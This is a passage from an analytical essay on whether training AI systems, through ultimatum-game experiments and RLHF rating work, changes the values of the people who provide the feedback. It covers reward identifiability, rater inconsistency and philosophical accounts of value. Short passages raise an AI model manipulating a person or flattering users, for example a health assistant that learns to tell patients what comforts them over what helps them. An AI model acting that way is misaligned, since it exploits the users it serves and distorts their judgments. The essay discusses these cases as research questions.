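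TRIADS, the WashU institute that funded the work, describes a version of the experiment in which the researchers told players that nobody in the study would face the trained AI. The results were much the same. This makes it unlikely that people trained a fair AI for strangers in the hope that strangers would do the same for them, a possibility that the 2023 paper had left open. But it also makes the behavior harder to explain, because a fair AI doesn't benefit anyone if nobody faces it. Players may have assumed that someone outside the study would use it. Kool suggests in WashU's article that the experiment may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought for the future. The researchers did not ask players about their motives.

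### The same dislike of unfairness, a different decision

Nothing so far conflicts with the separation claim. A standard formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt shows why. If the responder gets x dollars and the proposer gets a larger amount, y, the offer is worth this much to the responder:

$$U = x - \alpha (y - x)$$

The number α measures how much the responder minds each dollar of the gap. To someone with an α of 0.2, an offer of $2 out of $10 is worth 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.8. Rejecting it is worth nothing, so they accept. If they come to believe that a rejection will teach an AI to make fairer offers, and this is worth $1 to them, rejecting becomes the better option, although α is still 0.2. Only their belief about the consequences has changed, as with the rater who learned that the car sometimes swerves.

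A program that did not account for players' intent to teach it would wrongly infer that a player rejected $2 purely out of dislike for the split. Rejecting $2 for that reason alone requires an α above 0.33.

The researchers in the 2023 experiments did not tell players how the AI would learn, so players had to guess at the consequences. An AI might learn what people consider fair, or it might learn the lowest offer they will accept. Either way, a player who wants better offers has a reason to reject $2. But a selfish player who thought the AI would copy their decisions as a responder would have had a reason to accept $2.

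Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, set up that situation in three experiments. The AI now learned to respond to proposals, which would come from the player or from other participants in a later session. A player who taught it to accept $2 could later offer it $2 and keep $8. Accepting low offers would therefore have earned the player money both immediately and in the later session. People still rejected unfair offers, and the researchers conclude that the players relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

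I think the result is better evidence against selfish calculation than against deliberation. Someone could think hard about what to teach an AI and decide that it should refuse unfair offers, so we can't tell from the choice alone how long they thought about it.

A later paper gives some reason to think that players' decisions depend on whether they understand the training. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some players choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read how it would use their data. Most agreed to contribute, but most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved like people who had never heard about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, players' behavior changed in similar ways whether the explanation was brief or detailed.

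If just mentioning AI were enough to bring out a dislike of unfairness, the players who skipped the explanation should have changed too. But players chose whether to read it, and those who bother to find out what happens to their data may also be more likely to reject unfair offers when they think doing so matters.

### When the training stopped

Removing the reason for the new behavior is a harder test of the separation claim. In the 2024 study, the researchers invited players back for a second session and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. This removes the extra $1 for teaching a lesson from the formula, so a player whose α is still 0.2 should go back to accepting $2. But the change in behavior persisted among people who had trained an AI in the first session, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become habitual.

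Some explanations don't require a habit or a change in values. Players may not have believed that the training was over. Those who had tried to teach an AI to be fair may also have expected better offers the second time, and resented low ones more. Asking players whether they believed the instructions and what offers they expected would help test both possibilities.

If players did believe the instructions and their expectations were the same as everyone else's, there are three main ways to read the result.

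Habit has a fairly precise meaning in Kool's other work. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (Kool, Gershman and Cushman, 2017) contrasts planning, which is accurate but takes a lot of computation, with a less accurate system that takes less computation and produces habits. A player acting out of habit would reject a low offer without working out what the rejection would achieve. Psychologists often test for habits by removing the reason for an action and seeing whether people still do it, and the second session resembles such a test.

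However, the researchers removed only one reason for rejecting low offers. Players who had come to dislike unfairness more would still have had a good reason to reject them, without any failure of planning. Players in the 2023 experiments also saw only 12 unfair offers, in a session of about six minutes, which seems like little practice for forming a habit.

On the second reading, training the AI strengthened players' concern for fairness. In the formula, α might have risen from 0.2 to 0.4, which would be enough to make someone reject $2 even with no AI to train. Deciding what an AI ought to learn may have led players to think of each offer as fair or unfair, when they would otherwise have thought mainly about the money. They may also have inferred from their own rejections that they were people who stood up for fairness, as Bem's theory of self-perception suggests. But training the AI was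 another obvious explanation for those rejections.

The third reading is that players wanted to appear consistent. Someone who remembers turning down $2 may feel awkward about accepting it from the same researchers later. There is a little evidence that monitoring alone doesn't change responders' decisions. *Does eye-tracking have an effect on economic behavior?* found no difference in acceptance rates between ultimatum game players with and without eye-tracking. This result is also relevant to the webcam picture, but it doesn't rule out a wish to appear consistent, because those players had no earlier decisions to be consistent with. People can also want to seem consistent to themselves.

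### A different game or a longer wait

All three readings predict that players will go on rejecting low offers for a while in the same game. They predict different things in other conditions:

| | Different game about dividing money | Same game after several months | Same game, run by researchers who don't know the earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Little or no effect | Effect fades, but the familiar screen may bring it back | Effect remains |
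| Stronger concern for fairness | Effect appears whenever the player would get less than someone else | Effect remains, unless the concern itself fades | Effect remains |
| Wish to appear consistent | Effect appears only if the player sees a connection | Effect fades as the player forgets | Effect shrinks or disappears |

The different game would be the most useful test if it measures the same concern. The dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say, would not be ideal. A dictator who keeps most of the money ends up ahead, and Fehr and Schmidt use a separate number for how much people mind being ahead. Someone could become much less tolerant of getting too little without becoming any more generous.

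A better test would offer players a choice between $5 each and an unequal split that gives them $7 and someone else $15. With an α of 0.2, the unequal split is worth 7 − 0.2 × 8 = 5.4 to a player, who would take it. With an α of 0.4, it is worth only 3.8, and the player would prefer $5 each. A habit of rejecting low offers would not affect this choice, because there is no offer to reject.

No published experiment appears to have given former AI trainers a different game or compared the three readings after a long delay. The 2025 and 2026 papers deal with deliberation and consent. Treiman and colleagues said in 2023 that they did not know whether people would train an AI to be fair in other games, such as the dictator game.

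### Learning to reject offers on someone else's behalf

The closest evidence for a change in people's concern for fairness comes from an experiment without AI. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learending* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025), 200 people responded to proposals for splitting a dollar, some favoring the proposer and others favoring the responder. They also rated how fair many of the offers were.

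Next, they accepted or rejected offers on behalf of someone called the Teacher, whose money was at stake instead of theirs. After each decision, they found out what the Teacher would have preferred. For half the participants, the Teacher usually rejected only splits that gave the Teacher less than an equal share. For the rest, the Teacher also tended to reject splits that gave the Teacher too much. Participants gradually adjusted their decisions to match the Teacher's preferences. Finally, they played for themselves again.

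People rarely turn down a split that favors them, but those who had learned from the second kind of Teacher became more willing to do so. Their rejection rate rose by about 10 percentage points more than the other group's for offers of 70 cents, and by about 15 points more for offers of 90 cents. They also came to rate such offers about one point less fair on a scale with a midpoint of 4.

This is closer to rater training than the AI experiments are, because people learned through corrections to give the answers someone else wanted. They knew that the preferences were the Teacher's, yet their own decisions changed when their own money was at stake. A habit of rejecting certain offers could explain the decisions, but not so easily the ratings. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model in which people work out the Teacher's underlying attitude to inequality predicted their learning better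 than models in which they only learn which response goes with which offer. So they probably learned something more general than a set of responses.

However, the model describes how people learned what the Teacher wanted, which they could have done without coming to want it themselves. The Teacher's feedback also included fairness ratings, so the ratings were part of the lesson and not an independent check on it. And because participants played the same game again right after the lesson, some may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to apply it.

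I think a stronger concern for fairness explains the AI trainers' behavior at least as plausibly as habit does. Nobody had told them which offers to reject, so they presumably already held, to some degree, the standard of fairness they tried to teach. Training an AI may have made them apply it more strictly to their own decisions. If so, they came to give fairness more weight relative to money, and the separation claim would still be false even though they acquired no new value.

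## What raters' labels measure when language models are trained

The players in the ultimatum game chose for themselves what a fair AI should do, whereas paid raters of language models usually follow a standard that someone else wrote. Developers still often describe models trained on these ratings as aligned with human preferences, which suggests that collecting feedback only measures preferences people already have.

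"Only measures" can mean three things. It can mean that the procedure does not shape the labels, so another sensible way of asking would have produced much the same ones. It can mean that the work does not shape the raters, who finish it with the values they had before. Or it can mean that the finished model does not shape its users. Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a developer who dictates every label has shaped the labels completely, but the raters may forget the rules after work. A model trained on perfectly faithful labels may still change its users' minds. The separation claim is about the raters, and it assumes that the labels change.

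### How developers shape the labels

In 2022, OpenAI described how it had trained InstructGPT, an early language model shaped by RLHF. As Coyne recounts, the researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. They preferred applicants who agreed with them, and agreement below 75 percent counted against an applicant. They also graded applicants' replies to sensitive prompts. The researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences".

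In the same year, Anthropic's researchers gave crowd workers more freedom, letting them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The researchers did not screen the workers for agreement, though they discussed hard cases with them on Slack. Guidelines like those behind *Safe RLHF-V*, which exclude safety from the helpfulness score, leave raters much less room for interpretation.

Screening raters can change the labels without changing anyone's preferences. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants like blunt replies, and screening removes 30 of those 40 and nobody else. The share who like blunt replies falls from 40 percent of applicants to 14 percent of raters. Anyone who compares labels from before and after a new guideline therefore has to check that the same people gave both sets.

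Group training can change how the remaining raters label. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), raters who trained together and met weekly to discuss examples agreed with each other more than raters in an ordinary crowdsourced job did. One described working to get back to labels that were "consistent with the team as a whole". The raters may have come to understand the definitions better, or may only have settled on a convention of their own, as the groups in the vinegar auctions did.

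Small choices of wording and layout also affect labels, often unintentionally. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. They were less likely to say an outfit broke the dress code than to say it had the features the code prohibited. A system trained on the factual labels would therefore enforce the dress code more strictly than those people would.

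Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, report a similar effect of layout. In an experiment by Kern and colleagues, people marked tweets as hate speech or offensive language. They applied both labels more often when the two questions appeared on separate screens, and models trained on those labels performed better. Another study found that people flagged fewer tweets as they went on, perhaps because they were tired or had already seen worse.

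Labels also depend on what raters believe about the system, as in the example of the car on the cliff road. Dandekar and colleagues had people compare pairs of videos of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, some had watched the car drive well, some had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some had watched nothing. Those who had seen the crashes had a stronger preference for cautious driving than those who had seen good driving (p = .015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. Quality checks removed 113 of the 259 participants, and the analysis used only the answers that participants gave with the highest confidence.

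Dandekar and colleagues recommend that developers show raters a representative sample of what the system does, rather than keeping them uninformed. They distinguish this from manipulation, in which a developer hides failures to get the labels it wants. Both would change the labels, but only manipulation would give raters a false picture of the system.

The strict claim that the procedure doesn't shape the labels is therefore false. That alone is a minor criticism, because every survey affects its answers to some extent. It would be worse if many labels reflected no preference at all.

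### Labels with no preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' responses into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to say something. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot. A measurement artifact comes from confusion or inattention. The last type is a genuine preference, which may still be unsettled.

To see how common each type is, they looked for raters who had judged the same thing twice. In PRISM, a data set in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, they found 44 cases where a rater's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They then sorted the cases by hand.

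| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

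These are shares of only the inconsistent answers, so they don't show that most labels are non-attitudes. The sorting also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reason to care about the reply. They could think of none for a greeting, so they classified every inconsistent score for small talk as a non-attitude. But PRISM's raters judged replies within whole conversations, and a thank-you message that is welcome in one conversation may be irritating in another.

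Ghafouri and colleagues used a second data set, PluriHarms, to test whether wording matters. Its raters scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100, and the researchers found three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. A rater's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to a similar request in other technical terms. Three pairs are very few, and a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, but it is hard to see what stable view about reactors would produce those scores of 100 and 0.

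The paper's most striking figures concern what happens when a developer combines the scores. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, the researchers calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of as many of the rater's scores picked at random}}$$

A value near 1 means that the rater's scores within a theme are no more alike than scores picked at random. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When the researchers removed the less consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of requests.

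The 13 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, although the paper's abstract presents them as the shift that filtering causes. Dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The flipped verdicts come from simulations with five raters per request, where one changed vote can decide a close case. In an appendix, the researchers report 17 flips when all five raters came from the more consistent half, but also 11 when all five came from the less consistent half.

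The measure is also flawed, because requests within a theme can differ in how harmful they are. A rater who sensibly gives 10 to a question about privacy settings and 95 to a request for help tracking a former partner would get a higher inconsistency score. A rater who gave every privacy request an 80 would look more consistent and would also rate more of them as harmful. So the link between consistency and strictness may partly reflect how finely raters distinguish between cases, rather than whether they have a preference.

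I find the repeated and reworded items more convincing than the filtering result. They show that some labels carry little information about what the rater values, but not that most do. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many rating tasks are probably sound, particularly when one reply is clearly better than the other. They expect problems in judgments about politics, harm or emotional support, where the criteria are open to interpretation. They also leave open whether dropping inconsistent raters would improve the reward model.

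Calibration training can make raters more consistent, so high consistency afterward is weak evidence that their labels express their own preferences. For some purposes, though, the labels don't need to express those preferences.

### Whose standard the labels should follow

Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning that their verdict counts because they represent the public, much as a jury's verdict counts. Training raters toward an expected answer has a different effect in each role:

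| What the labels are for | Who should rate | Effect of training toward expected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Makes the labels more accurate |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Helps if the expected answers are correct |
| Evidence about the public's preferences | A representative group, or people who know what the public thinks | Hides part of what the labels should reveal |
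| Authority to decide for the public | A random, representative group | Removes the independence that gives the verdict its weight |

InstructGPT's raters mostly applied the researchers' judgment to more examples, so training them did not distort the labels. The same labels from the same raters would have been misleading if OpenAI had presented them as the public's judgment.

D'Alonzo and colleagues reach a similar point by comparing RLHF with two older practices, survey research and content moderation. Pollsters should not teach respondents the right answers, whereas content moderators should apply the company's standards instead of their own taste. RLHF combines the two practices, because developers ask people for judgments and also decide in advance what good behavior is. The paper examines OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onward and finds that RLHF falls short of the standards of survey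 research, including in how developers define the population whose views they want. It also finds that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge whose views a system reflects.

Coyne argues that developers cannot rely on the designers' judgment and also claim the public's authority. Raters no longer have independent authority if developers choose those who already agree with them, correct them with worked examples and overrule them when they disagree. A developer that does this while advertising public input also appears to share responsibility for the system's behavior with people who had little control over it.

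Designers can, however, sincerely want to follow the community's judgment instead of their own. Coyne accepts that this is coherent, but thinks the designers should then choose raters for how well they represent or know the community. He recommends splitting the rating task so that designers can treat each part differently. For example, doctors might rate medical accuracy, and a cross-section of the public might rate the tone of a political answer.

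Raters need some instruction, so even the public's own labels will reflect the developer's influence, but explaining a question is different from teaching the answer. Eckman and colleagues describe how survey designers spend weeks or months testing questions until most people understand them in the same way. If respondents misread "helpful", the designers rewrite the question rather than train respondents to give different answers.

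### What the work does to raters

Studies that measure people's own values before and after they rate chatbot replies are hard to find. The experiments with swapped replies and with the ultimatum game come close, but neither did this. Some studies of other kinds of labeling are still informative.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 people, including psychologists, teachers and teenagers, as they labeled AI-written conversations in which someone tries to influence an adolescent. They marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, each conversation contained. They labeled 30 conversations, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. On average, they kept only 65 percent of their original labels for each technique. They had also become faster and more certain, and language models learned slightly better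 from the later labels.

The researchers think the labelers became more competent, which fits the idea that people learn through practice how to report what they see. The evidence is limited, because agreement between labelers hardly rose and there was no comparison group that labeled the 30 conversations twice without doing the work in between. In interviews, some labelers said they had begun to notice manipulation in everyday conversations, and some had discussed the techniques with their children or peers. But people who learn to spot manipulation may dislike it just as much as before. Markiewicz and colleagues mention "a varying worldview" as one possible reason for changed labels, but they did not measure anyone's values.

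In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), researchers asked labelers to consider how their social position affected their judgments of fairness. Some revised their understanding of fairness as a result, while others wrote only a word or two. But ordinary rating seldom leaves time for this kind of reflection.

*Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, by Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), is the closest thing to a test of raters' values. In 2019, they asked 2,622 people in Germany and the United States to act as moderators. Each person saw eight invented social media posts, many of them hateful, rated how offensive and hateful they were, and chose penalties for the senders. A randomly chosen half of the participants gave their opinions on four general statements just before this task, and the other half did so just after it.

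People who had already rated the posts were 8 percentage points less likely to agree that others should be free to express deeply offensive opinions in public (confidence interval 4 to 12). They were also 4 points less likely to support an internet without government censorship, but that difference came only from the German participants. Support for religious freedom and for an anti-Muslim slogan did not change significantly overall, though support for the slogan fell by 5 points in Germany.

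Tolerance of offensive speech is much closer to a value than a label on a single post is, and nobody had taught the participants which answer to give, so the result counts against the claim that rating leaves people unchanged. However, the task may have changed how participants understood the question. "Deeply offensive" opinions might have made them think of a rude joke before the task and of a call to kill women, which was among the posts, afterward. Someone could answer differently under those two readings while valuing free speech just as much. The researchers asked only once, minutes after the task, so the shift may also have faded within hours.

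The experiment also cannot separate the effect of judging the posts from that of reading them, because everyone who read them also judged them. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a review of research on such content, combined eight experiments and found that exposure made people's attitudes more negative by 0.41 standard deviations on average. The results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find the opposite. The German participants moved the other way, against the anti-Muslim slogan. Being asked to judge hateful posts may have led them to reject the posts' message, but confirming this would require a group that read the posts without rating them.

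There is better evidence that the question raters answer affects what they come to believe. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) studied employees of a content moderation company, most of them in India and the Philippines. In one experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about Covid-19 were, then judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5 percent of the familiar headlines as true, compared with 45.3 percent of the new ones, and the difference was about as large for false headlines as for true ones.

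In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, some rated the headlines for accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them. This removed the effect for false headlines. Raters who are told to judge only a reply's tone, and not its truth, might be open to the same effect. That would be a change in belief, which the separation claim allows, but it would still affect the rater.

### What the model does to users

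*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* raises the worry that a model may change the people who use it, and even complete evidence about labels and raters would not settle whether it does. Ghafouri and colleagues mention a less dramatic possibility, a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time. The labels could be honest and stable in both cases. To find out whether a model changes its users, researchers would need to assign people at random to models trained on different labels and ask for their opinions beforehand and again some weeks later. If people who talked to a model trained on cautious raters' labels became more cautious than those who talked to one trained on bold raters' labels, the raters' guidelines would have influenced users through the model.

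## What a value is if answers alone cannot identify it

Even if a developer knew how a rater would label every possible pair, a change in the rater's values and a change in how the rater answers might explain the labels equally well. The delivery game contains an exact example.

### One set of labels, two sets of values

Every move in the ordinary delivery game has a certain result, and a point counts the same whenever the van collects it. The most the van can collect from a given move onward is therefore the points for that move plus the value of the next square. Putting this into the formula for regret and reversing the sign gives

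$$-R(A) = \sum_t \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)\big]$$

Call the quantity in brackets r′. It gives each move a number, so it is a reward function too, and minus the regret of a path is simply its partial return under r′. Both preference models put their totals into the same logistic function, so their predictions match exactly:

$$P_{\text{regret}}(A \succ B \mid r) = P_{\text{partial return}}(A \succ B \mid r')$$

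The two paths from earlier confirm this. A path's points, plus the value of its last square, minus the value of its first, come to −2 + 43 − 44 = −3 for path A and −3 + 47 − 44 = 0 for path B. These are the negatives of their regrets, which were 3 and 0.

So a rater who values coins, moves and deliveries according to r and has learned to judge by regret gives the same labels as an untrained rater who values them according to r′ and adds up the points. Under r′, a step toward the destination is worth 0 and a step away is worth −2. More labels from the same task would not show which of the two raters the developer had hired.

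Lessons in partial return raise the same problem. Someone who seemed to judge by regret before the lesson may have been adding up r′. If so, the lesson changed their values from r′ to r.

Watching the raters drive would not help either, as long as the task stays the same. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) prove that the same driving is best under r and r′. The best move from any square under r scores 0 under r′, and every other move scores less, so the best plan under r′ is also to make that move each time. They also point out that the usual way of training chatbots works equally well under both readings. Developers can treat the learned scores as rewards or as regrets with the sign reversed, and the chatbot will favor the same replies.

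### Closing a bridge

The two raters may differ when the roads change. Suppose a bridge on the direct route closes, a van that tries to cross it stays where it is and loses a point, and the only detour starts with a step back. A driver who values r takes the detour because reaching the end earns 50 points. But a driver who values r′ and attaches the old numbers to moves keeps trying to cross, because "drive onto the bridge" still scores 0 and the step back scores −2.

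*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) shows in general that a reward function like r′ can stop leading to good behavior when the consequences of actions change. But this failure depends on what r′ assigns its numbers to. If it assigns them to the journey from one square to another, a driver loses a point for staying put, and the scores under r and r′ differ by the same amount for every completed route from the same square, so both drivers take the detour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that a change of this kind preserves the best behavior in every environment.

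Economists face the same difficulty when they infer preferences from behavior over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily. Because the tax had hardly varied, researchers could not observe how Danes behave when it is low. Instead, they estimated car owners' preferences from their choices under the high tax, then calculated what the same people would do under other taxes. The forecast depends on having identified preferences that do not change with the tax, but several reward functions can explain the same past purchases.

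Labels would be enough to identify the reward if the developer knew the preference model. Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare paths by partial return, and make errors at exactly the rates the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, unlimited comparisons of path fragments determine the reward for every possible move. But if the developer has to teach raters to compare paths this way, the developer can't confirm from the labels that the teaching changed the preference model without changing the reward.

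Single chatbot replies leave no room for a difference between partial return and regret, but they have a similar problem. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes the chance that a rater picks one reply over another as

$$P = \text{logistic}(\eta + \beta\Delta)$$

Here Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, β is the rater's attention to that difference, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the longer reply. If β is 0.5, Δ is 2 and η is 0, the rater picks the better reply 73 percent of the time. Suppose this rises to 95 percent after training. β may have tripled, Δ may have tripled because the rater now cares more about whatever separates the replies, or η may have risen to 2.

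Xing suggests recording how long people take to answer. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, their choices gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but their speed gave a little. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. However, speed would be a poor guide to what training does, because repetition alone made Powell and Fazio's subjects faster.

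### Every action fits every value

One reply is that r′ is a contrived set of values because it depends on the map. A person who judged by regret on ten maps would need ten versions of it. A developer could reasonably prefer the simpler account, in which the person has one set of values and learned one rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that favoring the simplest explanation is not enough, in general, to infer a person's preferences from their behavior. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. If the observer knows nothing about the planner, any reward function fits any behavior, because some planner would always produce that behavior from that reward function.

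A person who always drives the van sensibly to its destination may want to make deliveries and be good at planning. But they may also want nothing and drive this way regardless, or want each move for its own sake. Or they may hate deliveries and be so bad at planning that they always do the opposite of what would serve them. These four explanations predict the same driving on every map, so closing a bridge to see what the person does wouldn't show which one is true.

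Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any full account of someone's values and planning implies what they will do, so the account can't be much shorter than the shortest description of their behavior. The strange accounts add only a few lines to that description. The account with reversed values and reversed planning is about as short as the sensible one, since it adds only two minus signs.

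A sensible account is probably longer than the strange ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each one is. For the students whose social security numbers affected what they would pay for a keyboard, it would have to specify how much of each offer came from bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. Their measure of length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

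The result does not show that people have no values, or that all these accounts are equally believable. Nobody seriously thinks a careful driver is trying to cause harm and failing. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable desire or a mistake. With enough of these assumptions, we can learn a lot about people's values from their behavior.

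In an appendix, they discuss a case much like rater training, except that an AI system manipulates a person, who then behaves like someone with different goals. Either the person's goals changed and they are pursuing the new ones competently, or their goals are the same and the system has stopped them from acting on them. The behavior would be the same either way, so choosing between these explanations requires judging which goals were plausible to begin with.

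Evidence about how someone reached a decision could narrow the possibilities. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. An observer who saw that she worked out the odds from the cards could tell that she wanted the money, but would first have to know which brain activity represented the cards. Asking her is easier, but it assumes that people report their reasons accurately, and some of the raters in Wu's experiment gave reasons for choices they had not made.

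How much a developer can learn therefore depends on its assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning how to act well. If the developer assumes only that the person's average shortfall disappears with practice, it can in general infer which action the person prefers in each situation, but not how the other actions compare. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to decisions they thought about for longer. On that assumption, a rater who counts points because regret is hard to work out may only be saving effort. But that explanation would be wrong for a rater who had thought long and hard and come to value something new.

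### How researchers divide up a patient's answer

Medical researchers have the same problem when they ask patients about their quality of life. A patient may rate their energy at 6 out of 10 before chemotherapy and at 6 again afterward, although they now need to sleep every afternoon. Sprangers and Schwartz, in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (1999), distinguished three changes that could hide behind such an answer:

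- Recalibration: the patient has experienced real exhaustion, and now gives a 6 to a level of energy that used to rate a 4.
- Reprioritization: energy matters less to the patient than it did, and time with family matters more.
- Reconceptualization: the patient now takes "energy" to mean being able to concentrate, rather than being able to climb stairs.

Researchers call recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization "response shift". The separation claim allows recalibration but not reprioritization, which is a change in values. Reconceptualization is harder to classify, because a rater who comes to understand "helpful" differently may care about the same things but name them differently, or may have started to look for something new.

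One common method is to ask patients after treatment to rate again how they were beforehand. If a patient originally said 6 and now says 8 about the same period, researchers attribute the two-point difference to recalibration. They have to assume the patient remembers the period accurately and uses today's scale for both the past and the present. A patient who believes treatment must have helped may remember the past as worse than it was.

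Oort's *Using structural equation modeling to detect response shifts and true change* (2005) describes a statistical method that does not rely on memory. It treats each answer as

$$\text{answer} = a + b \times \text{health} + \text{error}$$

where "health" is whatever a group of related questions has in common, and each question has its own a and b. If a changes for the question about energy while the other questions stay the same, the method reports recalibration. A change in b counts as reprioritization, and a question that starts or stops reflecting health at all counts as reconceptualization.

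The method must assume that some questions kept their meaning, because if patients recalibrated every scale by the same amount, the result would look like a change in health. b measures how closely the answers to one question follow the answers to the rest. Treating it as a measure of priorities is another assumption, because someone's energy can closely follow their general health without mattering much to them.

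A developer could still use this idea by asking raters several questions about brevity, accuracy and tone before and after they learn a rule about brevity, and asking the same questions of raters who never learn it. If only the trained raters' answers about brevity changed, a general shift in how they use the scale would be an unlikely explanation. The developer would still have to decide whether the raters now care more about brevity or only score it more strictly, which depends partly on what a value is.

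### What "untouched" could mean

Many economists who study biased decisions treat people as having consistent underlying preferences that mistakes distort. If researchers can identify the mistakes, they can correct for them and recover what the person really wants. On this view, training leaves values untouched if the underlying preferences stay the same, no matter how much the answers change.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticized this approach in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it models a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists. Suppose someone in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake comes first and fruit when the fruit comes first. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, they might still feel more like cake when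 they see it first, without making any error of reasoning. If so, there is no single ranking of cake and fruit to recover, and no fact about whether training preserved it.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that correcting people's preferences does not require an inner rational agent. On his view, economists can use preferences as evidence about what is good for people, and they can discount poor evidence without assuming that perfect evidence exists. Someone who puts salt in their coffee thinking it is sugar has made a mistake, whether or not they could rank every dessert in the cafeteria. This is a good defense of correcting obvious errors, but it helps less with the gambles, where neither the choices nor the prices were obviously wrong. A defender of the separation claim could accept a more modest version, in which "untouched" applies only to preferences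 that stay the same across reasonable ways of asking.

In another tradition, people's values are what they endorse when they reflect. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) describes an addict who wants a drug but also wants to be free of that desire. If values are the desires a person endorses, the addict does not value the drug. Similarly, a rater could develop an automatic dislike of long replies after months of labeling, regard it as a hazard of the job and try to correct for it. On this view, the rater's desires would have changed but their values would not.

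But reflection can lead the same person to different conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's views of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people who revise a choice to fit a rule may have only just accepted it. Philosophers often answer that the relevant conclusions are the ones a person would reach under ideal conditions, with full information and plenty of time. If a person would reach the same conclusions from every starting point, training leaves their values untouched as long as they can still reach those conclusions. If the conclusions depend on which arguments the person hears first, ideal reflection does not settle what the training was supposed to preserve.

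Charles Taylor thought that putting a value into words can change it. In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), he argued that people often begin with a vague sense of what matters to them, and that this sense becomes more definite as they find words for it. A rater may feel uneasy about certain replies without knowing why, until the rater reads a guideline that describes them as condescending. From then on the rater notices condescension, minds it more and can tell it apart from bluntness. This value comes partly from the guideline and partly from the unease the rater already felt.

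Taylor denied that people could talk themselves into any value at all, because a description can also get the original feeling wrong. The rater might try out "condescending" and then decide that the flattery was what bothered them. Still, for Taylor, training that gives people new words for what they care about cannot leave their values completely untouched. The better question is whether the words are faithful to what the person was trying to express, and people can answer it only by trying other words. But his argument gives no reason to think that learning to add up points would change anyone's values, because adding up points does not describe what matters.

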